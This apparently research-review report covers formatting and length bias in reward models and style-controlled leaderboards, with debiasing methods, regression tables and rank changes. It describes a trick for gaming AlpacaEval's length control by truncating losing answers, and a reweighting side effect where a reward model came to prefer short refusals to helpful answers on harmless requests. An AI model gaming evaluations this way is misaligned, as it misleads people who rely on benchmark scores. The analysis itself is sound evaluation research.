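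Correcting for bold text without reordering did as much damage as deleting more than half the data, and reordering eliminated that damage. Reordering made much less difference when correcting for lists, which are far more common than bold text in this data. The reordered version cut the list win rate from 92.5% to 54.0% and scored 72.9% on Chat Hard, slightly above the uncorrected model.

The method can fail because each batch contains answers to many different prompts, while the ranking loss only compares answers to the same prompt. A model could reach zero correlation by giving lower scores to every answer on prompts that attract lists, yet still score the list higher than another answer to the same prompt. The win rates near 50% show that this mostly did not happen here.

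### Training against a format detector

A correlation also measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0 for no bold words, 1 for five and 0 for ten, and the three cases are equally common. The bonus depends on the number of bold words, but its correlation with that number is zero.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose a method called DIR that replaces correlation with mutual information. This quantity measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. DIR maximises

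I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

where b is a label for the pair, such as which answer has more of the unwanted feature. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly. For the first, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss serves as a substitute. For the second, DIR trains a small classifier q to guess b from h, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. It then estimates an upper limit on the mutual information as the average over all pairs i of

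log q(b_i | h_i) − (average over j of log q(b_j | h_i))

This compares the classifier's success on each pair's true label with its success on labels borrowed from other pairs in the batch. If the representation reveals nothing about the feature, the two are equal and the estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. (The debiasing loss printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would reward the model for revealing the feature, evidently another slip.)

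To test format bias, Li and colleagues followed Zhang and colleagues' recipe and added pairs that deliberately favoured bold text and lists. The DIR model chose the bold version 51.2% of the time and the list version 52.0%. It was more accurate than the two-head method on Chat Hard (80.1%), Safety (89.6%) and Reasoning (92.2%), but less accurate on Chat (93.0% against 97.2%).

Li and colleagues almost certainly took their baseline results from Zhang and colleagues' paper, which weakens that comparison. They list six figures for each of three baselines, and all 18 match Zhang and colleagues' to the decimal. A fresh run would not have reproduced them exactly, because Li and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 and Zhang and colleagues from Llama 3, and the original 89.0% and 92.5% came from data without planted pairs. Some of DIR's seven-point lead on Chat Hard may therefore come from the newer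 starting model. The results also don't show how biased a standard reward model would have been in DIR's own set-up.

DIR also seems to leave much of the reward's dependence on length in place. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for one trained with DIR.

### Switching off internal units

Two other methods change the reward model's internal activations while it scores an answer. They leave its weights unchanged, so developers can apply them to a downloaded model without retraining it.

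*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that looks for individual neurons that track a bias. CIRM runs 500 RewardBench examples through the reward model and correlates each neuron's activation with five features of the text: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers and overlap with the prompt's wording. It selects the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. Whenever the model scores an answer, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with that neuron's median over the examples. These neurons then have the same value for both answers in a pair, so they cannot contribute to the difference in reward.

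CIRM barely changed the preference for bold text. Shinoda and colleagues used two corrected reward models to label new training pairs and counted how often the preferred answer had more bold. With CIRM, the share fell from 65.3% to 65.0% for GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and rose from 67.1% to 68.3% for FsfairX. RM-Bench Hard scores rose for GRM and fell for FsfairX, by two points or less. Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the loss of accuracy other corrections cause, but that is easier to achieve when the bias hardly changes. The bias may have changed so little because the automated search for settings selected only 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's.

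*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets Markdown more directly. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and made a copy of each with only the markup removed. Sun and colleagues looked for features that were much stronger, and consistently so, in the Markdown versions. They set the top ten to zero and converted the result back into ordinary activations.

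This raised the RM-Bench Hard score by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. The largest gain in the main experiment was 10.3 points, for a Tülu 3 reward model. That model lost 5.5 points on Easy and only 0.2 on Normal, as one would expect if it relied less on formatting and detected errors as well as before. SteerRM probably did better than CIRM because it used matched pairs, in which the two copies have the same words and differ only in their markup. In ordinary answers, a neuron that correlates with bold text may instead be responding to length or thoroughness. However, SteerRM needs an existing autoencoder for the language model from which the reward model was built.

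Most of the units that both methods identified are in the early layers. Sun and colleagues found most of their leading candidates in layers 1 to 3. This fits the idea that reward models detect Markdown as a surface signal before they process meaning.

### Adding or reweighting training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose counterfactual data augmentation in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Developers fine-tune a reward model on extra pairs, each made by rewriting an answer to change one feature. In principle, this can undo a bias in the same way that a few hundred planted pairs can create one. The outcome depends on how developers label the pairs. Always labelling the plain version as better keeps lowering the bonus for a list and can turn it into a penalty, while choosing each version half the time pulls the bonus towards zero. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that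 training on equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features makes a simplified reward model rely less on those features, without impairing what it learns about the relevant ones.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues tested their own version of counterfactual training as a baseline. They fine-tuned five existing reward models on a mix of ordinary pairs and rewritten pairs that covered several biases. Scores rose by an average of 2.0 points on RM-Bench Hard and 4.2 on Arena-StyleConflict. RM-Mistral-7B improved by 7.1 and 15.0 points, but InternLM2-7B got slightly worse on both. Bharadwaj and colleagues' recipe may perform differently, because this baseline covered many biases at once.

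Wang and colleagues keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. They first estimate each training pair's susceptibility, which measures how giving it more weight would affect the reward model's loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. To do this, they sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If the copies that do well on a particular training pair also tend to do well on Hard, more weight on that pair should reduce the Hard loss. The new weight of pair j is

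weight_j = 1 + α · s_j

where α sets the strength of the intervention and the values s_j are the smallest set of changes predicted to shift the benchmark losses in a chosen direction. Wang and colleagues chose to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights, and for these the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained the reward model again from the start.

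The Hard score of their Gemma 2 9B reward model rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The overall score hardly changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. On chat, the new model scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, so on average it no longer favoured either the elaborate or the plain form.

The method had a serious side effect on harmless requests that sound alarming. Easy accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2% because the model had begun to score short refusals above long, helpful answers. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, and restoring it to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Setting a separate target for each subject avoided the problem almost entirely, but the gain on Hard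 was then 10.2 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 was 4.3 points.

The method also seems to have corrected for length much more than for layout. Pairs whose preferred answer had more numbered items tended to receive lower weights, with a correlation of −0.075. Among pairs of similar length, that correlation was only −0.006, and the correlation for bullets also vanished. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reweighting did not really correct for formatting separately from length.

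Developers don't have to name the bias to use this method, but they need a benchmark that exposes it. The researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is an independent check. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia B200 chips. The resulting weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, raising the Hard score by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but the gain for a Llama model was only 2.8 points.

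### Editing the last layer

*BiasReducer* changes only the last step of the reward model, which turns the internal representation h of an answer into a score, w · h plus a constant. Liu and colleagues defined seven attributes in advance, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For each one, they trained a detector that reads the attribute from h, using both natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites. They then found the direction C in which h tends to move as the detector's output rises. The edit is

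w_new = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

When λ is 1, the new score is uncorrelated with the detector's output. A smaller value removes only part of the correlation, and a larger one reverses it. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues picked the λ that changed scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two points.

For each new data set, *BiasReducer* ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward model's scores vary with each one and how much each edit would change those scores. It combines up to four edits and doesn't require data on which answers people preferred. This raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench Hard and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. On the chat part of RM-Bench Hard, where the uncorrected models did especially badly, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 44.8%.

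It is unclear how much of this comes from formatting. For a small Skywork model, the method ranked flattery as the most important attribute on RM-Bench Hard and length on Arena-StyleConflict. A reward model that had started to favour short, plain answers would also score well on both tests. The two-point limit on ordinary pairs restrains such a shift but doesn't rule it out.

### What happens when policies train on the corrected reward

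The methods differ in what developers must supply and in how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | What developers must supply | Retraining the reward model | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a rule that detects the format | yes | matched pairs, RewardBench, trained policies |
| Two heads | a count of the format in each answer | yes | matched pairs, RewardBench |
| DIR | a label for which answer has more of it | yes | matched pairs and RewardBench for format, trained policies for length |
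| CIRM | a count and a few hundred examples | no | RewardBench, RM-Bench, trained policies |
| SteerRM | matched pairs and a sparse autoencoder | no | RM-Bench |
| Reweighting | a benchmark that exposes the bias | yes | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| *BiasReducer* | measurements and rewrites for each attribute | no | three bias benchmarks, trained policies |

The two-head method has some of the best results on reward models, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with it. Instead, they used the corrected model to rank eight language models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. The correction can therefore change a ranking, but these results don't show that the new order is better.

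Deletion did not stop policies from adding formatting. The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained on such a reward model still used more bold text and lists than before. Of the experiments on the other methods, only those on CIRM counted formatting in the trained policies' answers. Shinoda and colleagues used each reward model to label pairs for DPO and then counted the bold markers (two per bold phrase) in Gemma 2 9B's answers to a set of test questions.

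| Reward used for training | Markers per answer, GRM | Markers per answer, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Uncorrected | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| CIRM | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Simple length penalty | 18.3 | 15.3 |

A crude penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced bold text more than an edit aimed partly at bold text did. But with GRM, the penalty also lowered the policy's ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.2% to 50.0%, although its length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.8% to 61.5%. Part of the drop may reflect the AI judge's bias toward long answers.

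The other evidence on policies has the same problem. Li and colleagues' length-corrected policies produced shorter answers and won more comparisons, but the judge was another language model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers for *BiasReducer*. None of these ratings came from people, so they can't establish that readers were better off.

### Is zero the right target?

Most of these methods try to make the reward independent of formatting, and researchers count a 50% win rate in matched pairs as success. But a list can make an answer more useful, in which case an accurate reward should favour the list.

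Suppose half the prompts ask for recipes, where a list should add 0.4 to the reward, and half ask for opinions, where a list should make no difference. Lists are equally common in both groups and unrelated to the rest of an answer's quality, so the correct average bonus for a list is 0.2. If the format head of a two-head model learns this average, the quality head is left with the remainder, which is +0.2 for a list in a recipe and −0.2 for a list in an opinion. The quality head's score is then uncorrelated with lists, as intended, but it is 0.2 too low for every list, even when the prompt calls for one. A recipe with numbered steps now beats an otherwise equal one without them 55% of the time instead of 60%, and an opinion with a list loses to an otherwise equal one without it 55% of the time instead of 50%.

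Human preferences suggest that this problem is real. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test probably preferred the more structured version in about three-quarters of the pairs, so a reward model that chose it in only half would undervalue structure by about 25 percentage points. Even if the test overstated people's preference, it would be odd to aim for a reward model with no preference for structure on those questions.

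The accuracy tests would probably miss such an error. Zhang and colleagues removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, which are the pairs where a reward model might need to recognise useful formatting. RM-Bench doesn't test for it either, because its right answers depend on correctness, not layout.

DIR could make it harder to teach a reward model later which format suits which request. The two-head method removes formatting from the final quality score but leaves information about it elsewhere in the network. DIR is designed to remove that information from the internal representation. If it succeeded completely, the reward model could no longer distinguish an answer with a list from one without, so it could not learn to favour lists for recipes and prose for condolence notes.

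A better target would depend on the prompt. Sun and colleagues mention one such method for length, by Bu and colleagues (2025), which varies the weight given to length according to context. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained with it averaged 722 tokens per answer, against 754 for the baseline and 679 for DIR. None of the methods in the table adjusts its treatment of layout to the prompt. *BiasReducer* comes closest, but it selects its edits for a whole data set, so recipes and condolence notes in the same data set receive the same correction.

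Counterfactual training could be adapted without new mathematics, because its target comes from the labels. If readers preferred the list in 60% of matched pairs for recipes, those labels would pull the bonus for lists towards 0.41 rather than zero. Pairs for condolence notes could pull it below zero. Developers would have to collect such judgements for many kinds of request, preferably from people who had a use for the answer.

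## How style control adjusts a leaderboard for formatting and length

Arena's scores come from visitors' votes rather than a reward model, so its operators can correct for length and formatting only by changing the calculation that turns votes into scores. Style control adds the length and formatting of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry regression, which then estimates how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS introduced the method in August 2024, following a correction for length that Dubois and colleagues had made to AlpacaEval a few months earlier.

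### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts:

P(m beats b on prompt x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh((len_m − len_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x)

Here m is the tested model and b is the baseline. The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in their general strength. The middle part is the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ_m is the weight that length has in this model's comparisons. The last part adjusts for the prompt, where d_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline and ψ is how much a model's results depend on that difficulty.

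The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. A length difference of one standard deviation enters the equation as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995, so when one answer is already much longer than the other, lengthening it further has almost no effect.

Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and averaging the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

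After the correction, changing the length of a model's answers affected its score much less. Asking the baseline for more or less detail moved its score between 41.9% and 51.6%, a range of about 10 points instead of 41. Terse models gained, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, climbing 20 places. The open model Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, whose answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's, fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and dropped eight places, ending just below GPT-4.

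AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the difference falls slightly short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust for length, so its ranking still reflected voters' preference for long answers. The better match therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than the voters did, or rewarded it in different models. Dubois and colleagues note that the models that lost the most places were open models trained on preferences, whose developers may have been optimising for AlpacaEval.

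Because the method fits φ_m separately for each model, a developer could game it by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. The short answers would always lose, and the regression would predict a high win rate at equal length. Applying this to a set of GPT-4 answers produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. A weak penalty on large values of φ_m reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

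Dubois and colleagues noted that the same regression could correct for other biases, such as a preference for lists, if researchers added a term for each.

### Arena's regression, step by step

Style control starts from the regression that Arena already used. For vote i, let X_i be a row with +1 for the left model, −1 for the right model and 0 for every other model, and let Y_i be 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. The regression fits the scores β so that σ(X_i · β) predicts Y_i as well as possible. With model A on the left and model B on the right, X_i · β is β_A − β_B.

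LMSYS then adds a second row, Z_i, which describes how the two answers differ in four features: length in tokens, number of headings, number of bold elements and number of list items. If the left answer has a of something and the right answer has b, the feature is

(a − b) / (a + b)

followed by a normalisation. Dividing by the sum turns an absolute difference into a relative one.

| Left answer | Right answer | Difference | Feature before normalisation |
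|---|---|---|---|
| 520 tokens | 500 tokens | 20 | 0.02 |
| 40 tokens | 20 tokens | 20 | 0.33 |
| 10 list items | 5 list items | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 list items | none | 10 | 1 |
| 1 list item | none | 1 | 1 |

LMSYS chose this formula because 20 extra tokens hardly matter in a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one. AlpacaEval's tanh formula would treat the two cases alike. For formatting, however, any amount against none gives the ratio's maximum value of 1, so one bold word against none counts as much as fifty.

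When neither answer has any list items, the formula gives 0/0. LMSYS's post does not explain how to handle this case or what the normalisation does. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain both for a voting site whose ratings they fitted in the same way as Arena's. They set a feature to 0 when neither answer has any of it, and they standardise each feature over all the votes, so that one unit is one standard deviation. They also remove code blocks before counting Markdown; otherwise, a hash sign that starts a comment could be counted as a heading. A tie or a vote for "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side.

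LMArena has since released Arena-Rank, the software that computes its leaderboards, with a worked example of the style-controlled ranking, so other researchers can run the calculation on the company's published votes.

The last step is to fit everything at once:

P(left model wins) = σ(X_i · β + Z_i · γ)

The regression fits the model scores β and the style coefficients γ together, using the same loss as the ordinary regression. The leaderboard then shows only β, which is equivalent to setting every difference in length and formatting to zero. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies the equation to an automated benchmark and describes the adjustment as answering the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

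### How the fit separates a model from its style

The regression can separate the effect of length from that of content because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from vote to vote, and sometimes reverses. If model A's answers were always longer than model B's by the same proportion, votes between the two could not show whether A won because of length or content. When A wins more often in votes where its answer is longer than usual relative to B's, the length coefficient goes up. The regression estimates this one coefficient from all pairs of models, then applies it to the typical difference in length between A and B.

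Including the model scores changes the coefficients considerably. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. One standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression left out model scores, but only 11.0% higher odds when it included them. Much of the apparent benefit of bold text evidently arose because models that use a lot of it also win more often for other reasons.

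The method assumes that one set of coefficients fits every model and every prompt. AlpacaEval instead gives each model its own length coefficient, but this also made the truncation trick possible. On Arena, one developer's answers appear in only a small share of the votes used to fit the shared coefficients, so shortening its bad answers would barely change the coefficients.

### What the coefficients mean

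LMSYS fitted the equation three times, once with all four features, once with Markdown alone and once with length alone. The last two columns of the table show the coefficients from the full fit converted into more familiar units.

| Feature | All four | Markdown only | Length only | Chance of winning | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 56.2% | 43 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 50.8% | 5 |
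| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold elements | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 50.5% | 3 |

When two equally strong models give answers that differ by one unit in that feature and match in the others, the answer with the higher value wins with probability σ(γ). On Arena's rating scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a coefficient of γ equals 400γ / ln(10), or about 174γ, rating points.

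Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes and its answers are typically one unit longer. The ordinary regression would put A about 70 points ahead. Length accounts for 43 of those points, so A's style-controlled lead is 27 points, which corresponds to a 54% chance of winning at equal length.

One unit is the standard deviation of the ratio across votes, which LMSYS did not publish. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1, and comparing a response that has a list with one that has none, which gives a ratio of 1, is a difference of at least one unit. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the difference would be two units, with an effect of about 11 points. Either way, the effect is small compared with that of a clear difference in length.

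### Why the list coefficient falls

Adding length to the Markdown-only fit reduces the list coefficient by 72%, from 0.111 to 0.031, the bold coefficient by 66%, and the heading coefficient by 45%. Adding Markdown to the length-only fit reduces the length coefficient by only 7%.

The reason is that answers with more list items also tend to be longer. When the regression has no term for length, the list coefficient takes on part of its effect. In an ordinary linear regression, the part it takes on equals the length coefficient multiplied by the extra length that goes with one more unit of lists. The rule holds only roughly here, but it gives a useful estimate:

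0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32

When two answers are equal in headings and bold text, the one that leads by one unit in list items also leads by about a third of a unit in length. Most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

Formatting still has a smaller effect when length is held constant. An answer that leads by one unit in lists, headings and bold text together gains 13 points. LMSYS reported no margins of error, but for a single standardised feature the standard error is about 2/√n with n votes, or 0.009 with 50,000 votes. With an error of that size, the list coefficient would be clearly above zero and the bold coefficient only just above it, though overlap between the features would make both less certain.

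LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that all the Markdown effects were "second order". This describes the coefficients fairly, but it may understate how much formatting matters. A ratio that treats one bold word the same as fifty is a crude measure of how an answer looks, and crude measures tend to get coefficients that are too small. Because length is easy to measure and rises with formatting, its coefficient can then include some of formatting's effect. The coefficients also may not describe causal effects, because the votes come from ordinary use rather than an experiment.

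### Which models moved

A model's change in score depends on the coefficients and on how the length and formatting of its answers compare with its opponents'. If its answers exceed its opponents' by half a unit in length and one unit in each Markdown feature, it loses about 34 points, with 22 due to length and 13 to Markdown (the parts don't sum to the total because of rounding). The table shows how style control affected the ranks of some prominent models in August 2024.

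| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of the models in the table were tied for sixth place before style control, because models share a rank when the votes don't show which is better. After style control, their ranks ranged from fourth to eighteenth. Ranks can exaggerate a change when many models have similar scores, because a model that loses a few points may fall behind several others at once.

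The length and Markdown corrections affect models differently. GPT-4o-mini fell two places when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, and five when it adjusted for Markdown alone or for both. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length correction and eight from the Markdown correction. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose with the length correction, fell with the Markdown correction, and stayed in tenth place with both. This would make sense if Gemini wrote shorter but more heavily formatted answers than its rivals.

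The Markdown-only correction has a large effect partly because its coefficients also include some of the effect of length, so comparing the length-only column with the last column better shows what formatting adds. Between those columns, GPT-4o-mini fell from eighth to eleventh, Grok-2-mini fell from fifteenth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to tenth. Coefficients worth only three to five points per unit can therefore change a ranking when models have similar scores but differ greatly in how much Markdown they use.

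The results also depend on the prompts. In Arena's hard-prompt category, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh with corrections for both length and formatting, but only to seventh with either one alone. Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh with either correction or both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie for first with ChatGPT-4o.

### The coefficients on later Arena votes

LMArena repeated the fit in April 2025. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a length coefficient of 0.238, along with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for list items and 0.014 for bold text. The equation also had terms for tone and emojis, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2024, but they are close. One unit of length was worth 41 points, compared with 43 in 2024, and no Markdown feature was worth more than about five. Lists and headings swapped places, so their order in the 2024 results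 carries little weight.

In an independent analysis, Liu (2026) used about 98,000 votes from a set of 140,000 that Arena later released to predict winners from 11 features of the text, including word count, bold text, bullets and number of paragraphs. The resulting formula scored a randomly chosen winning answer higher than a randomly chosen losing one 65.6% of the time. Word count was by far the best predictor, as in Arena's own results, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. More bullets went with a slightly lower chance of winning.

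The negative result for bullets is compatible with Arena's positive list coefficient, because Liu counted bullets and numbered items separately and included the number of paragraphs, which overlaps with both. The regression also did not include model scores, so a feature could look helpful because strong models used it. To test for this, Liu looked only at votes between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. The coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14, which suggests that much of its apparent effect came from differences between models.

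In these close match-ups, text features still predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' overall win rates. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. But choosing pairs with nearly equal win rates guarantees that win rates will predict little. Two models that are equally good on average can still give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer may also be longer or more organised.

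### The same equation on other voting sites

Huang and colleagues fitted Arena's four features to votes on a much smaller group of models. Ten AI agents had each trained the same NVIDIA base model into a chat assistant. In October 2026, people at a conference and online compared these assistants and NVIDIA's own version. The agents then used the feedback to train their models further, and people voted again. The brackets give 95% intervals.

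| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round, 795 votes | Second round, 1,096 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold elements | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

One unit of lists was worth 51 points in the first round and 39 in the second. Both coefficients were at least seven times Arena's, and both intervals lay entirely above Arena's value. The evidence on bold text is much weaker because its effect was large in the first round but disappeared in the second.

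In the first round, NVIDIA's assistant led the best agent-trained model by 21 points before style control and was level with it afterward. Style control also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten agent-trained models from 365 points to 208.

These results show that another site cannot simply reuse Arena's coefficients and that its operators need to estimate their own. They do not mean that Arena's voters have come to like lists more. The assistants differed far more in basic competence than the leading models on Arena do, and one of them gave answers with a median length of just 61 tokens. If the length term did not capture the whole difference, voters who disliked such short answers would appear to favour lists. The small number of votes also leaves wide margins of error.

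Length coefficients vary between sites too. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, reports 0.141 for its own votes. It cites 0.27 for Vision Arena, where prompts include images, and 0.33 for Search Arena, where models search the web. One unit of length is worth 24 rating points on SciArena, 47 on Vision Arena and 57 on Search Arena. *SciArena* takes its low coefficient as a sign of less length bias and more reliable votes. That may be right, but if the figures use standardised features like Arena's, the unit will be smaller on a site whose answers are all of similar length. Voters there could respond to a given difference in length as strongly as Arena's voters and still produce a lower coefficient.

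The largest of these later analyses, by Zilinskas and colleagues, covers 137,113 French votes on 116 models. They standardised the plain difference between the two answers rather than Arena's ratio, so the sizes of their coefficients cannot be compared with Arena's. The results can still show whether formatting effects shrink in the same way. Each effect is the change in the odds of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The last column adds length and several measures of language, such as readability and variety of vocabulary, and uses slightly fewer votes.

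| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

The list effect shrinks at every step until it is too small to distinguish from zero. As on Arena, most of the advantage of lists disappears once the regression includes the features that usually accompany them. Bold text had the smallest of the four coefficients on Arena, but on Compar:IA it keeps an effect of about 18 rating points, which is larger than the effect of length.

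Differences in how the sites measure formatting may explain part of this. When one answer has no bold phrases, Compar:IA's plain difference still distinguishes between one and twenty in the other answer, but Arena's ratio does not. The language measures also overlap with length and account for some of its effect, so length looks weaker on Compar:IA than it would in Arena's equation. Different voters and newer models could also matter. Testing these explanations would require fitting both versions of the features to the same votes.

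## How format-controlled leaderboards differ in design

Anyone who runs a leaderboard with style control has to choose which features go into the equation, how to scale the differences between two answers, whose votes to count, and whether to show visitors the adjusted ranking first. Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes. SEAL Showdown, which the data company Scale AI launched in September 2025, collects votes from people during their conversations with a chatbot. Arena-Hard-Auto uses an AI judge instead of voters.

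| Leaderboard | Features controlled | Scaling of differences | Who votes | Adjusted ranking is the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | length, headings, bold, lists, plus two terms for votes from direct chats | difference divided by sum | site visitors | yes |
| Arena, search | the same kinds of feature, in a separate version | difference divided by sum | site visitors | no, since August 2025 |
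| SEAL Showdown | length, all Markdown elements together, loading time | plain difference | verified users of Scale AI's chat app | yes |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | length and Markdown | as on Arena | an AI judge | optional when introduced |

The scaling determines which pairs of answers count as very different in length. If one answer has 2,100 tokens and the other has 100, Arena's ratio is 0.91, close to its maximum of 1. If the answers have 6,000 and 4,000 tokens, the ratio is only 0.2. Showdown's correction is the same for both pairs because each differs by 2,000 tokens.

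### Arena's default text ranking

Style control began in August 2024 as an alternative view of Arena's text ranking and is now the default. Arena's pages do not give the date of the switch, but they narrow it down. In May 2025, LMArena's relaunch announcement still described style control as one of the site's features. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged every methodology change since July 2025. That log, the *Leaderboard Changelog*, starts on 14 July and has no entry for a new default on the text leaderboard. On 26 August, however, Arena announced that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which implies that adjusted scores were already the norm.

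The text ranking therefore most likely changed between May and mid-July 2025. The May post is weak evidence for the start of that range, because a site can call something a feature when it is already the default. The current default is clearer, since LLM Reference, an independent site that tracks benchmark scores, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view.

The default ranking appears to control for the same four measures of length and Markdown as in 2024. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 votes with token and Markdown counts for style control, but no labels for tone. The same post reports that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the ranking method still includes style control, without naming the features.

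Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. Its public archive of past leaderboards has no style-controlled rankings for code, images or video. The default text scores are adjusted for style, but a visitor could easily miss this. Arena's guide to its leaderboards, last updated in March 2026, explains the columns and filters but doesn't mention style control. It describes the ranking as a measure of how often people prefer each model, which is not quite true of an adjusted score.

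### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena tested sentiment control, which added the number of emojis in each answer and a label for the answer's tone to the equation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned one of five labels, from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to judge only the chatbot's manner, not the user's messages or how cheerful or grim the subject was.

LMArena fitted the equation once with every feature and once with only emojis and tone.

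| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headings | 0.0290 | – |
| List items | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold elements | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The emoji coefficient is less than one rating point per unit, so emojis had little effect on votes once the equation included tone and layout. The tone coefficients are about as large as those for Markdown.

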